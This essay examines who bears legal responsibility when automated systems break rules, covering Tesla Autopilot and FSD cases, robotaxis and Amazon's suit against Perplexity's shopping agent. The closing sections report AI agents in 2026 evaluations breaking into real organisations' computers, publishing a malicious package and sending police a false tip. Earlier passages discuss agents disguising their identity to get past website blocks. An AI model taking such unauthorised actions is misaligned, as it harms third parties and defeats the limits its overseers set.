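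In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million to punish Tesla. The first two sums are Tesla's share of the total loss, which jurors put at about $129 million.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Carscoops). It also objected to the jury hearing public statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk (Electrek (2026)). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected both arguments and ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

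Tesla has appealed, and business groups are supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. WLF, a group that campaigns on business litigation, argues in its notice *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If the court removes only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million, and the finding that a carmaker can share the blame with a driver who wasn't looking would stand.

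### Why prosecutors charge the person at the wheel

Most serious crimes require a mental element, such as intent or recklessness. Negligent homicide and gross vehicular manslaughter require only that the accused missed or ignored a danger that any reasonable person would have taken seriously, but even this must be true of a particular person.

A safety driver's fault is fairly easy to prove. The driver was in the car when it crashed and had a duty to watch the road, and evidence such as video can show whether they did. A jury can also easily imagine what a careful driver would have done.

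Proving the company guilty is harder. Suppose an engineer switched off the automatic braking because it kept stopping the car for no reason, a manager approved the change because a safety driver would be watching, and someone else decided that one safety driver was enough. Each decision sounds defensible by itself, and each relies on the safety driver. American law lets prosecutors charge a company for what its employees did, but they usually have to find at least one employee who had the guilty state of mind. The safety driver is therefore easier to prosecute, and everyone at the company can use the driver's presence as an excuse.

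The prosecution of Cruise over its crash report fits this pattern. Prosecutors could point to a report that left out the dragging and to staff who knew about it, so they did not have to infer a state of mind from the software's design.

Jurors in a civil case can divide responsibility by percentages, as they did in the Benavides case when they assigned 33% to the carmaker. A criminal court can't divide guilt this way, but a prosecutor could charge both the driver and the company, since convicting one doesn't clear the other. In Tempe and Los Angeles, prosecutors charged only the driver.

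The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. Two of her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, where attention went to the operators' errors and away from systems that had made those errors likely.

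Tempe looks like a good example of what she meant. Uber had given Vasquez a car that rarely required her to act, which makes watching the road dull and hard to keep up. It had also left the emergency braking to her. Vasquez got a criminal record, and Uber, which designed the arrangement, did not.

A good reply is that supervising a car is a real duty, and people accept it knowingly. Vasquez's job was to watch the road. Aziz Riad and McGee had driving licences, and McGee needed no technical training to know that he shouldn't search the floor for a phone at 62 mph. Excusing them because the software had made them complacent would excuse the inattention that supervision is meant to prevent, and other road users would be less safe. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts took the Los Angeles charges as a warning to other drivers not to rely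 on the software, which would have had little force if the driver had been let off.

The reply seems right, but it shows only that the supervisor deserves some blame, not that the company deserves none. It is also much stronger when the supervisor had a fair chance to act. McGee would have seen the end of the road if he had looked up, but a driver whose car suddenly swerves into the oncoming lane may be watching the road and still react too late. So before blaming the supervisor, a court or regulator should find out whether an attentive person could have prevented the violation.

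### The rolling stop

In those three crashes, nobody had asked the car to do anything illegal. With Tesla's "rolling stop", however, drivers could choose a setting that allowed the violation.

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to customers who were testing Full Self-Driving, or FSD, its more advanced driver-assistance system. Among the new functions was one that let the car go through a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to be met:

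1. The driver's chosen profile had the function enabled.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

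The car would then roll through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop.

Many human drivers roll through stop signs with much less care than this. Tesla knew of no crash or injury from the function in the 15 months it was in use. The function was still illegal, because cars must come to a full stop at a stop sign. It was also deliberate, since someone at Tesla had decided that the car should break this rule and specified when.

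Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The report says Tesla did so "voluntarily", though the timing suggests that NHTSA had made clear it wanted a recall. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update disabled the function. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners, tells them that their car has a safety defect, even though some had enabled the function because they liked it.

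The recall took the choice away from drivers. Police could still have ticketed anyone whose car rolled through a stop sign, because that person was legally driving. But a ticket to one driver would have left the setting available to all the others. NHTSA could act without deciding whether the drivers or the company had run the stop signs, because the company offered the option and could withdraw it from every car at once.

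### From a number to a named speed profile

Tesla's later speed settings are harder to classify, and NHTSA has been less decisive about them.

Until October 2025, an FSD driver could set how far above the limit the car would go. Version 14 replaced this setting with named profiles, which now run from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. According to Tesla's release notes, which The Autopian reproduces, the car picks its speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Tesla said in the notes that Mad Max would bring "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, and promoted it on social media as ideal for drivers who were running late (EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025)).

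Drivers can get a speeding ticket without using Mad Max. Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric car news site Electrek, was using FSD's Standard setting in Quebec when it took his car to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, less than two minutes after he switched the system on. In *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), he accepted that he had to pay the ticket. But he pointed out that under the old system he would have set the car to 15 km/h over the limit, and it would have stayed at about 65. He argued that if Tesla meant to hold him responsible for his speed, it should let him set it again.

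*Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World) describes a journalist's test in which only the Sloth setting kept to the speed limit, and the Standard setting drove fast enough to earn a ticket. A road-safety group in Belgium found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

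A driver stopped in Parker, Colorado, for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone insisted that he wasn't the one driving (Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* (2026)). He asked the police to call a supervisor. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026), the police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver, who remains legally responsible. The same article reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has refused to bring back driver-set limits, which he considers an anti-pattern, a programmer's term for a common solution that makes things worse.

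The police were right about the law. Britain's planned immunity for a person whose car is driving itself wouldn't have helped him either, because it excludes drivers who supervise an assistance system. Speed is also about the easiest thing to supervise, since it's shown on the screen and the driver can brake, choose Sloth or switch the system off. But Lambert's complaint is still fair. A driver who chooses "Standard" leaves Tesla's software to set the speed, whereas one who sets the car to 15 over has asked for a particular violation. The change gave Tesla more control over how far the car exceeds the limit, while the driver's legal responsibility stayed the same.

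NHTSA contacted Tesla about Mad Max soon after its release, but told the press that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" (Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025)). The driver was just as responsible for the rolling stop, which NHTSA had not tolerated. The agency does not appear to have obtained a recall of any speed profile. Perhaps it distinguishes a function that always breaks the law when it activates from one that goes faster partly because the surrounding traffic does. Speeding a little is also so common that a car that never did it would annoy people and might cause some crashes. Neither reason explains why the Standard profile should do 78 in a 50 zone.

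### Whether the driver had time to stop it

NHTSA opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, that examines how much a supervising driver can prevent. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concern cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable software fault rather than a run of careless drivers. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

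The document repeats that the driver is fully responsible "at all times". It then raises the question of whether some of FSD's actions are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". This is close to the test that the argument about moral crumple zones needs.

Suppose an FSD car is approaching a red light at 40 mph, or about 59 feet per second. If it brakes gently, at 8 feet per second squared, it has to start about 215 feet from the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 88 feet before touching the pedal. Braking hard, at 20 feet per second squared, takes another 86 feet, so the driver has to start reacting about 174 feet from the line. That is only 41 feet, or 0.7 seconds, after the software should have started to brake.

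In that time the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing and decide that it won't. A driver could brake earlier every time, but that would make the software nearly pointless. A driver who has seen it stop correctly at a thousand red lights will probably wait a moment too long at the next one. It would be harsh to call that inattention, though a traffic court might still fine the driver.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. That month it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which asks for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's view on whether "an attentive driver could have adequately intervened". It also asks what warning the car gives when it is about to do something that may break a traffic law. Those records could settle how much of the blame for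 each crash belongs to the driver.

NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for some of its answers to 23 February 2026, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA (2026)). The investigation was still open in April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), and NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or moved it to the next stage since. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a separate FSD investigation, which Electrek reports is about how the system handles poor visibility.

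### What a robotaxi passenger can choose

Unlike a Tesla driver, a robotaxi passenger cannot choose a speed profile, has no brake pedal, and can decide little more than where to get out. The company therefore makes nearly all the decisions that could break a moving-traffic law, so it is hard to see what a passenger could be punished for if the car speeds.

Tesla now runs robotaxis as well as selling cars to drivers, so different parties can be responsible for the same kind of violation. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, in a fleet it estimates at 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into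 claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

If the allegation is true, a Texas officer who catches one of these cars would cite the company that holds the state authorisation. If a Tesla owner's car drove through the same school zone at the same speed under FSD, the officer would cite the owner at the wheel, even though Tesla's software would have chosen the speed in both cases. Treating the two cases differently is justified only if the owner had a real opportunity to slow the car down, which they usually would in a school zone.

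### One illegal stop, three ways

The stopping place is the one choice that passengers do have, so it makes a good example. Suppose a man takes a robotaxi to a pharmacy in San Francisco. There is a bus stop right outside, and the nearest legal space is 200 yards away. The car stops at the bus stop, he gets out, and a parking officer tickets the car. It could have happened in any of these ways:

- **He asks for it.** He types into the app that he wants to get out at the bus stop and doesn't care that it is illegal, and the car does as he asks.
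- **The menu offers it.** The app lets him choose between "legal spaces only" and "closest to the door", and he taps the second.
- **The system picks it.** He enters the pharmacy's address, and the software decides that the bus stop is the best place.

The parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner in all three cases. That is convenient for the city, but it doesn't settle who should pay or who can prevent the next illegal stop.

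When the user asks the car to break a rule, he is the only person who knowingly wanted that particular violation. The company could reasonably charge him for the ticket if its terms allow it. But a taxi driver can refuse a passenger's request to pull into a bus stop, and gets the ticket if he agrees. The company similarly decided that its software would accept such requests, so it should still answer to the city. The user's share of the responsibility would grow if he had deceived the system, for instance by reporting that the bus stop had closed.

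The company has a weaker excuse when it offers the stop in its menu. It wrote the option, can count how many people choose it, and can delete it for everybody, as Tesla deleted the rolling stop. The passenger may not realise that "closest to the door" includes bus stops. A recall would probably be the wrong remedy, since a brief stop there is not necessarily dangerous enough to be a safety defect. Action by the agency that issues the permit would be better, if the agency were willing to act over parking.

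If the system stops at a bus stop without being asked to, the company alone should answer for it. The passenger only gave an address, and may not learn that stopping there is illegal until the car has already done it.

If the same man is supervising the software from the driver's seat of his own car, he has much less to complain about when he gets the ticket, because he could have driven on to the legal space. This is true whichever way the stop came about. The menu and the unasked stop still implicate the manufacturer, because its software would do the same for its other customers. But the man is now also responsible if he saw where the car was going and had time to prevent the stop, even if he didn't ask for it.

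The reason for the stop matters more if somebody gets hurt. Suppose a cyclist swerves round the stopped car and a bus hits her. In a civil case, a jury could divide the damages between the company and the passenger who insisted on stopping at the bus stop, much as the Benavides jury divided them between Tesla and McGee. A passenger who only entered an address would owe nothing. A prosecutor would have to look for somebody who knew about the danger or should have. The passenger's typed request would be the easiest evidence to find, even though the company had decided long before to let its cars obey such requests.

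## Whether the user or the company acts through a web agent

When a robotaxi stops illegally because its passenger asked it to, the company still gets the ticket. An AI shopping agent also acts at a person's request through software that a company runs. But in August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in Amazon v. Perplexity that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's online store. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, so other courts are likely to start from their ruling.

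### The assistant and its missing label

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works like Google Chrome, except that the user can switch on an AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a woman asks it to buy a phone charger from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click a particular button. The browser on her computer then requests the next page from Amazon.

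Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this after the launch. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a short label that identifies the visiting software to a website, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Perplexity decided not to send a label that would have identified its AI agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon still blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the label. Amazon also claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause its shopping agent and later brought it back disguised as ordinary Chrome, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

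Users kept sending the Assistant to shop on Amazon, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to deal with hacking. It is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Almost any computer used in interstate commerce counts as protected. Amazon also sued under California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

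### The March injunction

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney first indicated that the decision was close, but she granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

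Chesney relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. Its promotion rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to be sent to those friends within Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Under that rule, a customer's permission isn't enough for Perplexity to access Amazon's store once Amazon has refused. Amazon met the loss requirement by counting the time its staff had spent building tools to block Comet.

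Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that a series of stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had paused the order for the length of the appeal.

### How the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result

On 4 August a panel of three judges lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reasons as follows:

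1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person. In law that includes a company.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", however advanced it is, so it can't be the one that accessed Amazon.
3. Accessing a computer means entering it, as the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user's browser did, so the user entered, with the Assistant's help.
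4. Courts resolve any real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, under a principle called the rule of lenity. They read the CFAA the same way in civil cases because the words are the same.

Even if the Assistant is a tool, the company could be the one using it to enter a website. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity had done so, and answered that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entry. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the route the traffic took. The panel took its description of that route from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

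The rule of lenity strengthened the conclusion, but it applies only to a truly ambiguous statute. Smith thought that Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, was too far from the purpose of an anti-hacking law. He also worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, Amazon customers who told it to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. That risk is a good reason to be careful with a criminal law, but it doesn't help identify who entered Amazon's computers.

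Smith wrote that this case and Power Ventures differ "in several respects" but explained only one. The earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. That is a difference in the courts' reasoning, and it leaves open whether the facts also differed. In *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the law firm Cooley suggests that they did, because Power's own systems sent the messages without going through a user's machine.

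Perplexity preferred a 2022 case, Meta v. BrandTotal, in which a browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial judge in that case would not extend the CFAA to such passive collection. Smith accepted that the Assistant appeared to do more, so neither precedent fitted well.

Smith is least convincing on California's law. That law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on which page to open next. That seems to count as causing access. Smith allowed that California's definition might be broader, but answered in a few sentences that the user was still the one accessing the computer.

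The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but the customers had chosen to use it. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

### Who was in charge of the shopping

Amazon had the stronger argument about control. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout but doesn't decide which charger to buy. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

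Amazon developed this argument when it asked a larger panel of 11 judges to rehear the case, in a petition that FindLaw dates to 18 August. A user might say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software would then choose Amazon, log in with the user's stored password and click through to the order. Amazon argued that because this user "never chose to visit the Amazon store", Perplexity must have made that choice. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon also accused the original panel of applying the wrong standard of review. The court denied the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

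The paper towel example is a problem for the ruling. Perplexity could reply that someone who has saved an Amazon password in the browser expects it to shop at Amazon. That is probably true of most users, but a choice of shop inferred this way is much vaguer than the opinion suggests.

Amazon also has ordinary commercial reasons for wanting to know which visitors are agents. It compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop can't make that decision about agents if it can't tell them from people. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that websites need some power to exclude visitors to fend off hostile attacks, but says they will claim more of it than they need.

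The civil liberties groups were more persuasive about what would follow if Amazon won. The ACLU (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that liability would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. For example, a reporter might use an automated browser to check whether a shop charges some customers more than others. On Amazon's theory, the shop could withdraw its permission by writing to the company that makes the browser, and the reporter's next search could then be a federal offence. A shop that wanted to hide its pricing would have good reason to do this.

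Amazon's lawyers could answer that its case concerned password-protected accounts. The Ninth Circuit had already held in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", so a ruling for Amazon might not have affected much of this research. But the reporter may need to log in to see the price a particular customer would pay.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that Amazon's own rule could be used against it. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites, and any of those retailers could object. Amazon may well deserve a way to make agents identify themselves, but that doesn't justify exposing anyone to prosecution for hacking because a customer used a browser Amazon objects to.

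### What the court left open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" under the two computer statutes, on the evidence gathered for a preliminary injunction. It did not decide whether Amazon can withdraw authorisation from an agent that a customer has invited in, so Power Ventures still governs that question. It also did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

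Contract claims can be worth more than that footnote might suggest. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ with the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A contract claim against Perplexity might be harder to win. HiQ had itself broken the agreement, whereas Amazon's terms bind the shoppers who accept them, and Amazon would have to show that they bind Perplexity too.

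Amazon has nonetheless turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is only an allegation, but the ruling depends so heavily on what those servers do that it could lose its basis if the disputed statement was about that.

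An older case suggests that a software supplier can lose even when its customers operate the software. In 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers get seats for popular concerts, and won on several legal theories. Goldman says the facts are still unclear, but he thinks the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG relayed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block.

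Goldman wonders whether the Perplexity ruling means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether RMG means that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds. The two results are easier to reconcile if, as he describes, requests reached Ticketmaster through RMG's network, since Comet's requests come from the user's own computer. But both suppliers are accused of helping customers get past a block, and the Ninth Circuit gave that accusation almost no weight because it never reached the question of authorisation.

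### A browser on the company's servers

Some agents don't use the customer's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If the woman who wants a charger gives the job to such an agent, the company's machine contacts Amazon, opens the page and logs in with her details.

Under Smith's reasoning, the company has probably now entered Amazon's computers. Cooley warns developers that agents that bypass the user's computer carry more legal risk. Amazon would still have to prove that the entry was unauthorised, but under Power Ventures a letter telling the company to stay out might be enough. The woman's request, the charger she receives and Amazon's objection are the same in both cases, but the company may be breaking a criminal law in only one of them because of where the browser runs.

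Distinguishing agents that run on the user's computer from those that run on the company's gives engineers a clear rule, and users can watch an agent browse on their own computer and close the window. But courts have not always decided who acted by where the machine was. In the Cablevision case, a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they had pressed the button to record.

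Wu proposes asking whose purpose the agent was serving. If it was doing what the user asked, the company behind it should be presumed to have the user's right to access the site, wherever the browser runs. The company would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, for instance by copying Amazon's prices into its own database while buying the user a charger.

This would treat the two chargers alike, and it has some support in Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018). Rimini used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download support files for Oracle's customers. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer law, because the customers were entitled to the files.

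Wu's test is harder to reconcile with Power Ventures, where the users' consent wasn't enough after Facebook had refused. A court could say that Power was acting for itself, since the invitations advertised Power. That seems fair, but the users also chose to send them, and plenty of agents will serve both their user and their maker. Amazon also can't see what the user asked for. Wu answers that Amazon can study the agent's requests and get the rest through the courts, which is slow and expensive.

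### An agent that chooses how to get in

Now suppose the agent runs on the woman's computer and Amazon blocks it. Without instruction from her, the agent changes its label to look like a different browser, tries again and buys the charger. The traffic still passes through her computer, so on Smith's reasoning she is still the one who accessed Amazon. But she didn't choose the disguise and may never find out about it.

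The court left room to avoid this result by not deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. If Perplexity's servers had sent the instruction to change the label, Amazon could argue that Perplexity was in control at the relevant moment. Wu would probably still side with Perplexity, since he argues that disguising the Assistant only helped it finish the customer's shopping. That argument is reasonable when the customer is buying a charger, but less so if an agent guesses a password to finish the job. In such a case, it may also be hard to find anyone with the intent the CFAA requires, because nobody ordered a break-in.

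A court that takes up this invitation will have to decide how much control makes the developer, rather than the user, the person who enters. Goldman expects the line to be hard to see and the litigation to be expensive. Every agent depends on its developer for thousands of small decisions, and the opinion gives no way to tell which of them would amount to that much control.

### What users are exposed to

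EFF welcomed the ruling because it recognised that users operate the tool. The same reasoning makes users the obvious people for a website to blame, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against them.

For an ordinary customer the risk looks small. She has her own account and password, so Amazon has given her access. The Ninth Circuit has long refused to read the CFAA so broadly that everyday computer use becomes a crime. The Supreme Court took a similar view in Van Buren, where a police sergeant had looked up a number plate for money. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department's policy forbade using it for that purpose. A customer who sends a prohibited agent into her own account seems to be in a better position than he was. Her position would be worse if Amazon closed the account and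 she had the agent get in some other way.

She faces much more risk under her contract with Amazon. The terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who use agents in breach of them, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any over the Assistant. Losing an account with years of orders and subscriptions is a considerable penalty, but Amazon may be reluctant to impose it on customers who are trying to buy something.

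Amazon has started to warn its customers, however. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who had sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon objects to Muse because it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon is accusing the customer of a breach, even though she can't check either company's claim or change how Muse identifies itself.

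If other websites follow, people may have to read the terms of every site before they let an agent visit it. Someone who asks an agent to buy paper towels can't do that, because they don't know which shop it will pick.

### Why the shopper answers and the passenger does not

The Comet user and the Waymo passenger both tell a company's software what they want and leave it to work out the individual moves. If the car makes an illegal U-turn, California sends the notice to the company. The Ninth Circuit, however, held that the Comet user was the one who entered the online store.

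Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Texas rewrote its traffic code to specify who gets the ticket when software is driving. The CFAA has no such provision, so the judges had to apply the word "whoever" to an AI agent, and they had to read it narrowly because the statute is criminal. NHTSA had more freedom when it accepted software as a car's driver in 2016, because nobody faced prison under the rules it was interpreting, such as where a brake pedal must be.

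The result depended little on control, as two hypothetical changes to the case show. If Congress copied Texas and made the company that runs an agent answer for whatever the agent accesses, Perplexity would count as having accessed Amazon, though its control over the Assistant would be the same. If the law stayed as it is but the browser ran on Perplexity's servers, the company would probably also count as having accessed Amazon, though neither it nor the user would have gained any control over the shopping.

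Control does justify part of the difference. A passenger can't influence how a robotaxi drives, so they don't choose an illegal U-turn. Amazon objects to the agent accessing its site at all, and users who name Amazon have chosen that access. The closest equivalent on the road would be a private estate that admits residents but bans robotaxis. A resident who gives the car the gate code has decided to go in and has every right to be there, so it would be strange to treat the visit as a break-in by the robotaxi company.

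Perplexity, not its users, chose the label that would identify the Assistant to Amazon, and few users can have known there was a choice. Perplexity could also change the label for all of them with one update, and that kind of control is the main reason for holding a robotaxi company responsible for its cars. The Ninth Circuit was probably right that an anti-hacking law is a poor way to hold a company responsible for the label. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would put the duty directly on the company, and courts would not have to decide whether the user or the company had accessed Amazon's site.

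## When an AI agent breaks a law nobody told it to break

A shopper who sends Comet to Amazon has at least asked it to shop there. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Another agent sent a false tip to the police. A person who did these things on purpose could face prosecution. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the agents' actions by early December 2026, and it is hard to say whom a prosecutor could convict.

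### The tasks the companies set

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said that it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products, to measure the most the models could do. It also said that the test computers had no direct internet access.

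OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents that got onto the internet to look for answers were mostly stuck on those 198. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and they broke into its servers over several days. OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

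Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which Anthropic had its Claude models try to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

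Anthropic later found a fourth case. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a fifth in August, in which the model had internet access by design, not through a misconfiguration (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini models had done so too.

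In the Philadelphia case, which did not involve hacking, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). One of the pages belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

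### Who found out, and what officials did

| Incident | First known act (2026) | Who traced it to an AI company's agent | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 July | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| First three Claude break-ins | April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | Anthropic | 9 September |
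| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Anthropic | 9 October |

The public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion within a week because Hugging Face noticed it. The company had already reported it to the FBI when OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

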